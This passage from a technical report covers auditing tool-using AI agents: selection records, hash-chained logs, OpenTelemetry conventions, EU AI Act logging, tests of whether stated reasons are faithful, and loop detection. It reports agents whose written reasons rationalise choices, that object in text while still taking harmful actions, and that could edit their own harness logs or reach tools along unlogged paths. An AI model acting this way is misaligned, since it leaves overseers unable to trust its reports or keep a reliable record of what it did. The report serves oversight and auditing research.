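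Even a correct link shows only where a value came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, distinguishes influence from support, since a tool's output can affect a decision without justifying it. The survey labels possible flows of content "candidate" links and keeps them separate from established support. A selection record can likewise mark an origin as an exact match or a guess.

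The approval field holds the policy version, the policy's decision, the approver if there was one, and the exact action the approver saw. Praxa ties each approval to one fixed form of an action, so if the agent later rewords an approved email, the approval doesn't cover the new text. Refused calls need entries as well. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026), agents send proposals to a central component, which adds one entry to a permanent log for each decision. The entry for a refusal includes the rule that the proposal would have broken.

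The harness should be able to record a result as "uncertain", as well as "success" or "failure". If a payment request is sent but times out, the payment may or may not have gone through. A harness that records this as a failure may pay twice, and one that records it as a success may never pay. Praxa records such a result as "uncertain" until a separate check of the outside system shows whether the action happened. Each retry should have its own entry, with a pointer to the first attempt and a note of whether the model requested the retry or the harness made it automatically.

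The last field links the choice to the earlier steps it depends on. Nian and colleagues point out that ordinary traces show what each step did but not what it relied on. A link to the search that found the tool saves the auditor from looking for that search in the rest of the trace. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) similarly ties each tool call in its sample log to a session, a plan and a permission token. An investigator could then list which calls used a given permission after the plan changed.

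### A complete entry, and the same entry without its candidates

The invented entry below is for an agent that has to count a customer's unpaid invoices. The agent got the customer number in step 9 and searched for tools in step 11. A real harness would write most of the entry before the call and add the result afterwards under the same identifier, because existing entries in an append-only log can't be edited.

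```json
{
  "id": "sel-12",
  "run": "run-83f1",
  "step": 12,
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:14:22Z",
  "config": {"model": "model-a-2026-10", "system_prompt": "sha256:77b0..."},
  "need": "count one customer's unpaid invoices",
  "query": "look up invoices in billing database",
  "catalogue": {"snapshot": "sha256:9c1e...", "tools": 412},
  "loaded_earlier": ["crm.find_customer"],
  "candidates": [
    {"rank": 1, "tool": "billing.run_sql", "score": 0.81, "access": "read-write"},
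    {"rank": 2, "tool": "billing.list_invoices", "score": 0.78, "access": "read-only"},
    {"rank": 3, "tool": "crm.get_account", "score": 0.55, "access": "read-only"}
  ],
  "chosen": "billing.run_sql",
  "stated_reason": "It can count the invoices in one call.",
  "arguments": {"sql": "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM invoices WHERE customer = 4417 AND paid = FALSE"},
  "argument_origin": {"4417": "step 9, exact match", "rest": "written by the model"},
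  "approval": {"policy": "tools-v7", "decision": "allow", "human": "not required"},
  "result": {"state": "completed", "output": 3},
  "attempt": 1,
  "retry_of": null,
  "depends_on": [9, 11],
  "previous_hash": "sha256:e04d..."
}
```

Suppose the company has a rule that an agent may not use a read-write tool for a service when a read-only tool for that service is available to it. The automatic policy check didn't include this rule and let the call through. The auditor can still tell that the agent's choice broke the rule, even though the query did no harm, because the search returned `billing.list_invoices`, which is read-only, and the agent chose `billing.run_sql`, which can also change or delete data.

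Without the `candidates` field, two different runs would leave the same entry. In the run above, a read-only tool was available, and the agent violated the rule by not choosing it. In the other, the search returned only `billing.run_sql`, so the agent complied with the rule, but the result points to a poor search index. The entry doesn't show which run occurred, so the verdict on whether a read-only tool was available is ⊥.

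The catalogue's hash identifies the list of tools but doesn't contain it, so it can't show which tools the agent saw. If the company kept the snapshot, an auditor could confirm that `billing.list_invoices` was one of the 412 tools, but not that the agent saw it. Running the old query again could restore the list the agent saw if the company had also kept the search index and the search always returns the same results. That list may also be in the agent's full message history, unless the harness has shortened the history. The rule can't be checked only if the list is missing from all of these sources.

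The shortened entry would still score well on the usual measures. Nian and colleagues judge a recorded action's completeness by whether it has the fields needed to reconstruct its external effect. The SQL command and its output are enough for that, so the entry could score 100% without answering the auditor's question.

### Recording in the model's output, the harness or a gateway

The fields come from different parts of the system. The model supplies the need and the stated reason, and the harness can require them as arguments of the search or load tool, as in the client-executed form of OpenAI's tool search. The model is an unreliable source for the other fields because it may leave out a candidate or misreport an argument, and it has no information about the harness's automatic retries.

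The harness has access to more information about each tool choice than any other component, including the search results, the tool definitions sent to the model, refused calls, approvals and retries. However, a coding agent such as Codex CLI can run shell commands on the machine that holds the harness's log, so it may be able to edit the log file just after the harness writes it.

Companies with many agents can instead send all their tool calls through a gateway, a server between the agents and the tools. The gateway records each call as dispatched, with the caller's identity and the result, in the same format for every harness. It does not receive calls a harness refused or commands an agent runs locally. It also has no list of candidates unless the tool search goes through it.

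The most complete record combines all three under a shared call identifier. The harness writes the selection record, including the model's statements, and the gateway separately logs each call, so an auditor can compare the two. If a call in the gateway log has no matching selection record, the agent reached the tool by a path the harness did not log.

### Tool calls from code that the model writes

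Some agents write a short program that calls several tools, instead of requesting each call separately. Anthropic's 2025 post on advanced tool use describes this method alongside tool search. The results of the calls go to the program, and only its final output enters the model's context. This saves tokens, but it also leaves most of the calls out of the conversation.

Suppose a company asks an agent to contact customers with overdue payments, and the model writes this program:

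```python
for c in crm.list_overdue():
    if c.balance > 1000:
        email.send(to=c.address, template="final-notice")
    else:
        sms.send(to=c.phone, template="reminder")
```

If 212 customers are overdue, the program makes 213 tool calls, but the conversation contains only one request to run code and perhaps the output "212 customers contacted". A reviewer who reads only the tool names would see a single call to a code tool, much as every execution in the fixed-set design appears as `call_tool`.

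A gateway records the 213 calls with their arguments, order and results, but not why one customer received an email and another a text message, because the condition on the balance exists only in the program. The harness should therefore save the program, the functions the program could call, and an identifier that links each call at the gateway to the run of the code. Those functions replace the candidate list. The program needs only one selection record, since the model chose between email and text messages once, when it wrote the condition.

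The gateway also misses anything the program does without it, such as deleting a local file or connecting directly to a website. Running the program in an isolated environment whose only network connection leads to the gateway prevents direct connections. The environment also needs its own log of file changes. These conclusions are based on how the components are connected, not on an experiment.

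### Protecting the record against changes

A detailed record is of little use to an auditor if someone could have edited it. Nian and colleagues define four levels of integrity. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries without detection, as in an ordinary database table. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic check protects their contents. Level 2 links the entries in a hash chain:

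hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The hash of entry i covers its content rᵢ and the hash of the entry before it. Changing entry 12 changes its hash, so the hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 13. Someone who controls the whole log could still edit an entry and recompute all the later hashes. At level 3, digital signatures prevent this, as long as whoever makes the change doesn't have the signing key. An outsider can check the signatures without relying on the original system. Aegis reaches level 3 within its 8.3 milliseconds.

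*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the option of anchoring the chain in a public transparency log. It also reports that a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. Few systems seem to have such logs. Wang and colleagues found that the works they surveyed rarely reported tamper-evident traces.

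A signature protects a log entry only from the moment of signing. If the log was editable for a week before someone signed it, the signature can't show whether entries were changed during that week. A signature also doesn't make an entry true. If the harness records the wrong candidates, the signed entry will still be wrong.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Companies that already monitor their software may prefer a common format to one of their own. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its traces consist of spans, each describing one timed operation, and its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of the spans' fields. The project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) says the repository had no official release as of 21 August. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran,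 2026) reported on 4 December that everything in it still has the status "Development", so field names can change.

OpenTelemetry's conventions cover part of a selection record. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines an `execute_tool` span that records the tool's name and description, a call identifier, the arguments and the result. A `retrieval` span records a query and a list of documents with identifiers and scores. OpenTelemetry designed this span for finding information, but a harness could use it for tool search by treating each tool as a document. A field in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the tool definitions available to the model, but instrumentation omits their optional parts by default.

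That list has no field for an approval, a stated reason or the origin of an argument. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* similarly argues that the fields show which agent software ran, which helps a developer, but not who authorised it to act. An operator can add custom fields for all of these but would lose some compatibility.

The defaults also suit debugging better than auditing. Arguments, results, search queries and retrieved documents are opt-in, so a standard installation might record that an agent called `billing.run_sql` but not the SQL it ran. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money, which would leave random gaps in an audit log. Holloran notes that the span for a model call should also cover automatic retries. This measures the total delay accurately but combines several attempts into one span.

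Support for OpenTelemetry is nonetheless spreading. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reported in October that Anthropic had added OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform as a public beta. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adding the conventions to each new framework takes substantial engineering time, and that the project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work.

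### The record-keeping duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will make logging a legal duty for some agents. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of what people use them for. These would normally include an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that tidies a user's calendar. According to Ojewale and colleagues, the article requires providers to build in automatic logging that lets regulators verify whether a system operated in line with its intended purpose and its obligations.

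The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists record-keeping under Article 12 among the duties whose dates the original proposal moved. The core obligations remain the same, according to FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*.

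Article 12 doesn't require a selection record or a list of candidate tools. Whether a company needs either depends on what it has to demonstrate. If the intended purpose includes using read-only tools wherever possible, that will be hard to verify from a log that doesn't list the candidates. Article 26(6) of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months, as Ben notes in a post for the vendor Grepture.

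### Privacy, secrets and storage

The fields that make a record useful also make it sensitive. A complete log may contain the user's task, personal data the agent retrieved, and access tokens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that this makes the log a high-value target. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how operators collect evidence, and acknowledge that they have not worked out how to reconcile detailed records with rules requiring companies to hold as little personal data as possible.

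Passwords and access tokens are the easiest data to keep out of the log, because the model rarely needs them. In Praxa, a separate broker holds the credentials and makes the outside call, so they need not appear in the logged arguments. Users may still paste a password into a request, so the harness also needs a filter that removes likely secrets before it writes an entry.

Redacting personal data can make it impossible to tell from the log whether an agent broke a policy. If a company forbids its agents to email customer data to outside addresses, an auditor cannot find violations in a log with every address blacked out. The harness can instead replace each outside address with the label "external", which is enough to check this rule. A plain hash protects the address less than it appears to, because someone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A hash computed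 with a secret key prevents this.

For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive content outside the trace and recording only a reference to it. The company can then set separate access rights for that content, so an engineer can investigate a slow tool without reading customers' emails. The company can also erase a customer's data without breaking the hash chain, provided the chain covers a keyed hash of each argument rather than the argument itself. An auditor could still verify that the entry existed and that nobody had changed it, but could no longer read the argument.

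Candidate lists take up little space if they refer to tool definitions by hash. In Anthropic's example, 58 tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens, so each averages about 950 tokens, or roughly 3.8 kilobytes of text. Copying five full definitions into each of a million selection records would take about 19 gigabytes. Storing five 64-character hashes per record instead would take about 0.3 gigabytes, plus a single copy of each definition.

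An operator can also keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. Arguments and results contain most of the personal data, and an operator with no legal duty to keep them might delete them after a few weeks. Tool names, candidates, policy decisions and hashes reveal less about customers, and an auditor may need them months later. The operator has to keep the tool definitions as long as the records that refer to them, or nobody will be able to read the descriptions that the hashes identify.

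## How far a logged reason explains a choice

The sample entry in the previous section includes the agent's reason for choosing `billing.run_sql`: "It can count the invoices in one call." The harness observed the call, so the log can establish that it happened. The reason is only text the model wrote. It describes the tool accurately, but the model may have picked `billing.run_sql` because it came first in the search results.

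### Three claims and their tests

The weakest claim about a reason is that it is plausible, meaning that it fits the task and the tool. A reviewer tests this by comparing the reason with the request, the candidate tools and their descriptions. The descriptions can be wrong, so a model can repeat one accurately and still give a false reason. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpaqueToolsBench* that public MCP tools have inconsistent documentation, and that even the creator of an AI-based search tool can't predict how it will handle every case.

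A stronger claim is that the reason predicts the choice. To test this, a tester can remove the tool's name from the reason, show the remaining text and the candidate tools to a person or a second model, and ask which tool the agent chose. If the claim holds, these guesses should be more accurate than guesses made from the candidates alone. A stricter test keeps the reason fixed, has the agent's own model generate the call several times, and compares the results. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that the text its models write before a tool call does not determine the exact call.

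A reason can pass both tests without having caused the choice, because a model that has already chosen a tool can describe it well. The strongest claim is that changing the facts cited in the reason would change the choice. To test this, a tester could edit the description of `billing.run_sql` to say it can't count records, then run the choice again. If the model still picks it, the stated reason wasn't decisive. The tester should also change something not cited in the reason, such as the order of the candidates, which should make no difference. Each version needs repeated runs because a model's output can vary. If the model picks the same tool in 20 runs out of 20, the true rate at which it picks that tool is above 86% with 95% confidence.

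### The order and wording of descriptions

The order in which tools are listed often affects which one a model chooses. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two functionally identical tools with the same description. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76.7% and zero. Any reason that cited a feature of the first tool would have applied equally to the second.

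Faghih and colleagues then changed the wording of one description but not the tool behind it. With the most effective edits, both models used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. An accuracy score would hardly reveal this preference. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, but it handled 78.9% of requests correctly, close to the 81.0% it achieved with identical descriptions.

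Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found similar effects in five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, with thinking turned off or set to its minimum. The candidates in each comparison differed in only one field. By rotating their order, the researchers could estimate the effects of the field and the position separately:

Pr(Y = i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

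Here Y is the position of the chosen tool, and xᵢ is 1 if the tool in position i has one version of the field and 0 if it has the other. β measures the effect of the field, and γᵢ measures the effect of appearing in position i rather than last. Argument schemas had the largest effects. Among the statistically clear estimates, the median size of β was 3.82, which multiplies the odds of a choice by about 46.

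Very small details could affect which tool the models chose. When an email tool's recipient argument was named `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose that tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. With `receiver`, they chose it in 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` seems to call for an identifier rather than an email address. When two order-placing tools differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials.

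When a request included a CC recipient and only one tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. Listing order therefore seems to matter most when tools are nearly equivalent, which is also when a logged reason is hardest to check.

*BiasBusters* (2025) notes that randomising the order of tools can reduce position bias, but that a preference for particular tools needs deeper changes. Favouring the first result in a ranked search can be sensible, because it was usually the right tool in Repantis and colleagues' test. The logged reason about counting invoices would still leave out the influence of the ranking.

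### An illustrative example

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to email a delivery date to a customer. The search returns two suitable tools, `atlas.send_email` and `beacon.send_email`. Atlas's description mentions delivery receipts and Beacon's mentions templates, but the task needs neither.

| Run | First in the list | Other change | Tool chosen | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
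| 1 | Atlas | None | Atlas | "Delivery receipts will confirm that the customer got the message." |
| 2 | Beacon | None | Beacon | "Templates will keep the message clear and consistent." |
| 3 | Atlas | Atlas's description no longer mentions receipts | Atlas | "It needs only an address, a subject and the text." |

The reasons in runs 1 and 2 are plausible, and a reader could guess the tool from either one. But swapping the order changed the choice, while removing the receipts didn't. If repeated runs gave the same pattern, position would be the best explanation for the choice. An auditor with only the record of run 1 could not discover this, which would matter if, for example, the company allowed only Atlas to handle customer data.

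### Testing the influence of the context

Besides the tool list, an agent's context may contain old notes, retrieved records and text from strangers. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such material influences choices it has no authority over. In their example, an agent has to send Alice a contract. Its context contains her address from a trusted directory, along with an outdated memory and an untrusted note that name other recipients. The agent may use the right address even though the note made that choice less certain.

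The researchers divided each task's context into eight pieces of evidence, called factors, and labelled each factor separately for the choice of tool and for each of two argument values. A factor is valid if its source has the authority to settle that decision and it supports the correct answer. It is invalid if its source lacks that authority and it supports a competing answer. Most other factors are neutral. For example, an outdated address competes with the correct recipient but not with the decision to call `send_email`.

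The model's support for an answer y is a sum over the answer's tokens:

v(y) = Σₜ [log qₜ − log(1 − qₜ)]

Here qₜ is the probability the model gives to token t after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. For a one-token answer with a probability of 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 and the score is about 2.2.

In the main experiment, Liao and colleagues added one statement to the context and changed only the label that marked its source as trusted or untrusted. The models discounted the untrusted statement but didn't ignore it. A statement in favour of a competing answer lowered the correct answer's score by 2.079 on average when its source was trusted and by 1.098 when it wasn't. Reductions of that size would lower the probability of a one-token answer from 90% to about 53% and 75%, respectively.

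Most of these shifts in score did not change the action. Five open-weight models each made the same 1,350 decisions across 450 tasks. Changing the source label changed the answer in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct answer, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. For competing statements, changing the label from trusted to untrusted corrected 4.0% of the answers and made another 1.2% wrong.

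In another experiment, the researchers removed a valid factor, as might happen when a trusted lookup fails. In one task, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, while an outdated preference said four. Qwen3-4B answered two when it had the full context, and four after the researchers removed the authorisation. When they also removed the outdated preference, it answered two again. This pattern of right, wrong and right again occurred in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons. It is evidence that the invalid factors affected the answer, but with several present, it doesn't show which one did.

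Liao and colleagues also scored all 256 subsets of the eight factors to look for combined effects. For factors a and b, the combined effect is v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅), the part of the score that neither factor explains alone. These results are harder to interpret. When nearly all the evidence was present, combinations containing invalid factors were no more prominent than expected by chance, and a simpler measure based on changes in score was better at predicting changes in the action.

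The tasks deliberately contain conflicting evidence, so these percentages are not error rates for deployed agents. The labels also involve judgement, and the consensus of outside annotators matched the researchers' labels in 78.9% of the cases they checked. An explicit rule about which sources to trust reduced errors caused by untrusted competing statements from 14.9% to 9.5%, but the source label still changed about 5% of answers.

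The study's method could also be used to test stated reasons, which the study did not examine. If an agent's stated reason is that Alice's address came from the directory, a tester can delete the directory entry in one run and the untrusted note in another, and see which deletion changes the recipient. Scoring the answer requires token probabilities, which open-weight models provide. With a closed model, the tester can still compare the calls the model generates.

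### When the decision precedes the reasoning

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts may not faithfully explain its choice, because the choice can sometimes be predicted before the reasoning begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would call a tool. On two benchmarks, the probe separated calls from non-calls with an AUROC above 0.90 before the model had written any reasoning. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random call above a random non-call. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

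The researchers then altered the activations to push the models towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A similar push in an unrelated direction reversed none.

One user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it treated the volume tool as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. Two AI judges reviewed one set of 58 decisions that the push had changed from no call to a call, and agreed that in 53 of them the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions.

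This is good evidence that a written reason can be a rationalisation. It doesn't show that all reasoning is rationalisation, because the push was artificial and didn't change every decision. The tests also concerned whether to call a tool, not which tool to choose. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found a similar pattern in decisions to refuse or comply with a request. Turning on thinking left the outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts.

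A model's text sometimes contradicts its action. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model had made a substantive tool call in a safety test. In 8.57% of them, the model refused or objected in its text but took the harmful action anyway, so an auditor who read only the text would count those cases as safe. For Llama-4-Scout, the share of such cases was 50.37%.

An agent's stated doubts about a result are also an unreliable guide to what it does next. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents falsified tool results. On average, the agents adopted 68.0% of the falsified web search results. In some traces, the agent adopted the false result after questioning it or even stating the correct answer.

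### Recognising the need for a tool without calling it

A selection record can also show that the agent correctly stated that it needed a tool but then made no call. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) calls this "intent without action".

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured how often models' tool calls match their need for a tool. They had four small models answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model on any question it failed at least once. They then offered each model a calculator or a search tool. The models' decisions about whether to call a tool didn't match the need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

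Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily in 38.2% of arithmetic problems and failed to call it when needed in 3.5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 15.0% and 39.0%.

In the two models that Cheng and colleagues traced in detail, probes showed that the activations usually contained a correct signal of whether a tool was necessary, but the models often acted against it. This suggests that the failure occurred in turning the signal into a choice. The probe directions for "necessary" and "about to call" were nearly unrelated at the point where the model produces its next token. The first probe may detect only that a question looks difficult, which wouldn't show that the model represents its own need for help. Still, using the signal to force or block calls cut Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on new factual questions.

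### Requiring a reason before each call

If models often fail to act on such a signal, making them first write about whether they need a tool might help. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using six models and 2,250 tasks, some of which needed a tool. In one condition, the model had to reason about the need for a tool before it could call one.

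The two Llama models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. Their outputs stated an intention to call a tool but almost never contained a valid call. The Qwen models did better. When Qwen3-14B was prompted to use tools sparingly, reasoning reduced its loss of accuracy on easy tasks from 14.9 to 6.6 points for each call saved per task. On hard tasks, where the tools mattered most, the loss was still 34.7 points.

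*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Turning on thinking nearly eliminated unnecessary calls but increased missed ones, whatever the prompt style. Reasoning may be more useful in longer tasks. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), access to MCP tools helped a reasoning model operate a computer but worsened the performance of a non-reasoning version, although the two models also differed in other ways.

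Sun and colleagues asked for reasoning about whether to use a tool at all, so their results don't measure the effect of requiring a one-sentence reason for choosing one tool over another. The results still show that a developer should check for lost tool calls before requiring such a reason, especially with older or smaller models.

The position of the reason field also matters. A model generates text in order, so a reason that comes after a decision can't have influenced it, as *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) notes for models that control physical agents. In a typical tool call, the name comes before the arguments, so a reason among the arguments is too late to affect the choice of tool, though it could affect later arguments. In the search-and-load design, the harness can require the reason before the identifiers in `load_tools`, so the reason can affect the choice but isn't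 guaranteed to.

A short reason adds few tokens to a run. If each one takes 30 tokens and stays in the history, a hundred calls produce 3,000 extra tokens and resend about 148,500. That is roughly 2.5% of the 5.95 million tokens in the earlier hundred-call example. Long reasoning before every call would add many more.

### What a reason field is good for

A reason field is most useful for finding records that need attention. If the reason refers to paid invoices but the user asked about unpaid ones, a reviewer can spot the misunderstanding without replaying the run. If it refers to a feature the tool lacks, either the model made a mistake or the tool's description is wrong. Software can search for both kinds of mismatch, and for reasons that state a need but have no tool call after them.

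A tester can also use the logged reason to decide what to change in a replay. Testing every possible influence on a choice would take many replays, but the property named in the reason and the order of the candidates are two good places to start. The selection record contains the ranked candidates and their descriptions, so the tester can alter either and run the choice again. When several candidates have nearly equal search scores, the harness could also randomise their order and log it. Over many runs, this would show how often position decides the choice, without any replays.

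A logged reason should not serve as evidence that a call was permitted. If a rule allows a read-write tool only when no read-only tool is available, the harness should check the candidate list, because a model's statement that it found no alternative may be false.

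## Recognising unproductive loops in a trace

Replaying a choice can show what influenced it, but only after the run. The operator also needs to know during the run whether the agent is making progress. An unproductive loop is a series of steps that adds no information and brings the task no closer to completion. Software can recognise some of these loops by comparing calls and results, without interpreting anything the model wrote.

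### What loops look like

In the simplest loop, the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent ran the same search for an unvisited server three times and got the server at row 3, column 0 each time, because it did not mark that server as visited until later in the run.

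Polling looks like an unproductive loop but is useful. An agent waiting for a long job may make the same status call every minute until the result changes from "running" to "done".

An agent can also alternate between two states, for instance by turning a setting on, off and on again, or repeat a longer cycle. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, had language models solve a mechanical puzzle by choosing which of four joints to move. They count any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a run as a loop, such as trying joints A, B and C and later repeating that sequence.

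Repeated failed calls sometimes have a cause outside the model. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) compares six agents on difficult research questions. One agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, sent its search queries as a list, but the harness accepted only a single piece of text and rejected about 11% of the agent's searches. Many of the rejected searches looked like repeats. Excluding them reduced the share of near-identical consecutive queries from 4.8% to 1.5%. The remedy in this case is to fix the query format rather than stop the agent.

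Other loops contain hardly any calls. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent had to identify a battle monument. For 71 turns it announced searches without making one. It searched once, on turn 72, found the result irrelevant, and made no calls in the remaining 28 turns. The run ended after 100 turns with an empty answer. A detector that only compares calls would miss this loop because the trace contains a single call. The harness also contributed to the failure by letting the agent continue after messages without a tool call. In the agent loop that Bolin describes, such a message ends the turn.

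In another failed run from *OpenResearcher*, the agent searched 64 times and never opened a page. It named the rapper Tyler, The Creator, but the correct answer was the Ghanaian musician Gyedu-Blay Ambolley. The queries printed in the paper all differ, so checking for identical queries would probably not reveal this loop either.

### The exact-repeat test

Chen and colleagues give a precise test for exact repeats. Each step t has a signature made up of the call and its result:

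xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

sₜ = 1 if xₜ = xᵢ for some i < t, and 0 otherwise

Here aₜ is the call and oₜ is the result. The function κ standardises the call so that spacing and argument order make no difference. The result has to match byte for byte. A step with sₜ = 1 is a repeat, and a run loops if it contains at least one repeat. The loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

The invented trace below is for an agent that has to download a file from an export job.

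| Step | Call | Result | Exact repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_tools(query="export job", limit=5)` | `jobs.status`, `files.get` | No |
| 2 | `search_tools(limit=5, query="export job")` | `jobs.status`, `files.get` | Yes, of step 1 |
| 3 | `jobs.status(job=7)` | "running" | No |
| 4 | `jobs.status(job=7)` | "done" | No, because the result is new |
| 5 | `files.get(path="export-7.csv")` | "Error: file not found" | No |
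| 6 | `files.get(path="export-7.csv")` | "Error: file not found" | Yes, of step 5 |

Two of the six steps are repeats. A detector that requires four identical steps in a row would miss both. A test that ignored results would also flag step 4, where the result showed that the job was done.

The test compares each step with the whole run, so it also catches an agent that alternates between two calls. In the sequence A, B, A, B, the third and fourth steps are repeats if the results stay the same. The test also catches repeats with other work in between, as in the server example.

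The repeat test can still flag a useful step. If the job had been running at step 4 as well, that check would count as a repeat, although waiting was right. A coding agent may also run a test, edit the program and run the test again. If the test fails with the same message, the second run counts as a repeat, but the agent has learned that its edit didn't work. A harness can reduce such errors by treating polling tools separately and by ignoring earlier matches once the agent has changed something relevant.

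A repeat can also go undetected if a tool adds the current time or a new identifier to each result, because no two results will match. In *Fix/update controller is_stuck()*, the developers of the coding agent OpenHands agreed that the check should compare the content of a command's output and ignore the command's identifier.

### Reworded searches

An agent that rewords its query makes a new call each time, so it passes the exact-repeat test even if it keeps looking for the same thing. Liu and Zhu measured rewording by the overlap between the words of consecutive queries, A and B:

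J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They classed a query as a repeat if the overlap was at least 0.85 and as a new angle if it was below 0.25. Anything in between counted as adding or dropping a constraint.

This measure is easy to compute but does not capture meaning. "Look up customer invoices" and "find customer invoices" share two of five distinct words, which gives an overlap of 0.4. "Retrieve billing records" shares no words with either query, so it would count as a new approach, although an agent might use all three to look for the same tool.

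Near-copies were rare in the six agents' searches. They made up 5.0% of moves for gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate agent, and at most 1.5% for the others. GLM 5.1, the most accurate, had none. Kimi K2.6, the second most accurate, tried new angles in 70% of its moves, so doing this often was not a sign of low accuracy.

A detector for near-copies would have missed nearly all of the unproductive searches Liu and Zhu found. The benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, has 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the relevant documents for each question, so Liu and Zhu could check whether a search, together with any pages the agent opened before the next one, turned up relevant documents the agent had not already found. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches turned up no new relevant documents. Operators usually have no such annotations, so this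 measure is better suited to studying agents than to monitoring them.

Flagging every similar call would produce many false alarms. Chen and colleagues looked for near-duplicates, which they define as calls to the same tool with different arguments that either return an identical result or differ only by a small edit. When Qwen3-8B had the full history in context, near-duplicates occurred in 75.7% of its tasks and were more common in the tasks it solved than in those it failed. Many were probably ordinary exploration, such as checking one cell of a grid after another.

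Tool searches allow a simpler test, because the selection record lists the candidates each search returned. If a reworded query returns the same tools as the previous query, in any order, the search has added nothing. A harness can check this by comparing the two lists. If they differ, the agent has at least seen a new option.

### Detector thresholds

Agent frameworks make similar checks during a run, but most wait for more than one repeat. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* describes a check that covers everything since the user's last message and looks for the same action with the same result four times, the same action failing three times, three agent messages in a row without progress, or six cycles of alternating between two steps. The message rule would have caught the agent that kept announcing searches, if the harness counted the agent's reasoning as messages.

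Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* documents a detector that is on by default in an open-source agent framework. It triggers when the agent makes the same call three times in a row or alternates between two calls in an A-B-A-B pattern. zeptoclaw, a small open-source assistant, checks for three uses of the same action among the last eight, so the repeats don't have to be consecutive. It also checks whether the screen has stayed the same three times in a row, which can reveal an agent that clicks different buttons to no effect.

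*MTA-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that answers questions about images and text, has one of the strictest stopping rules. Search ends after two failed calls in a row, even if the calls differ.

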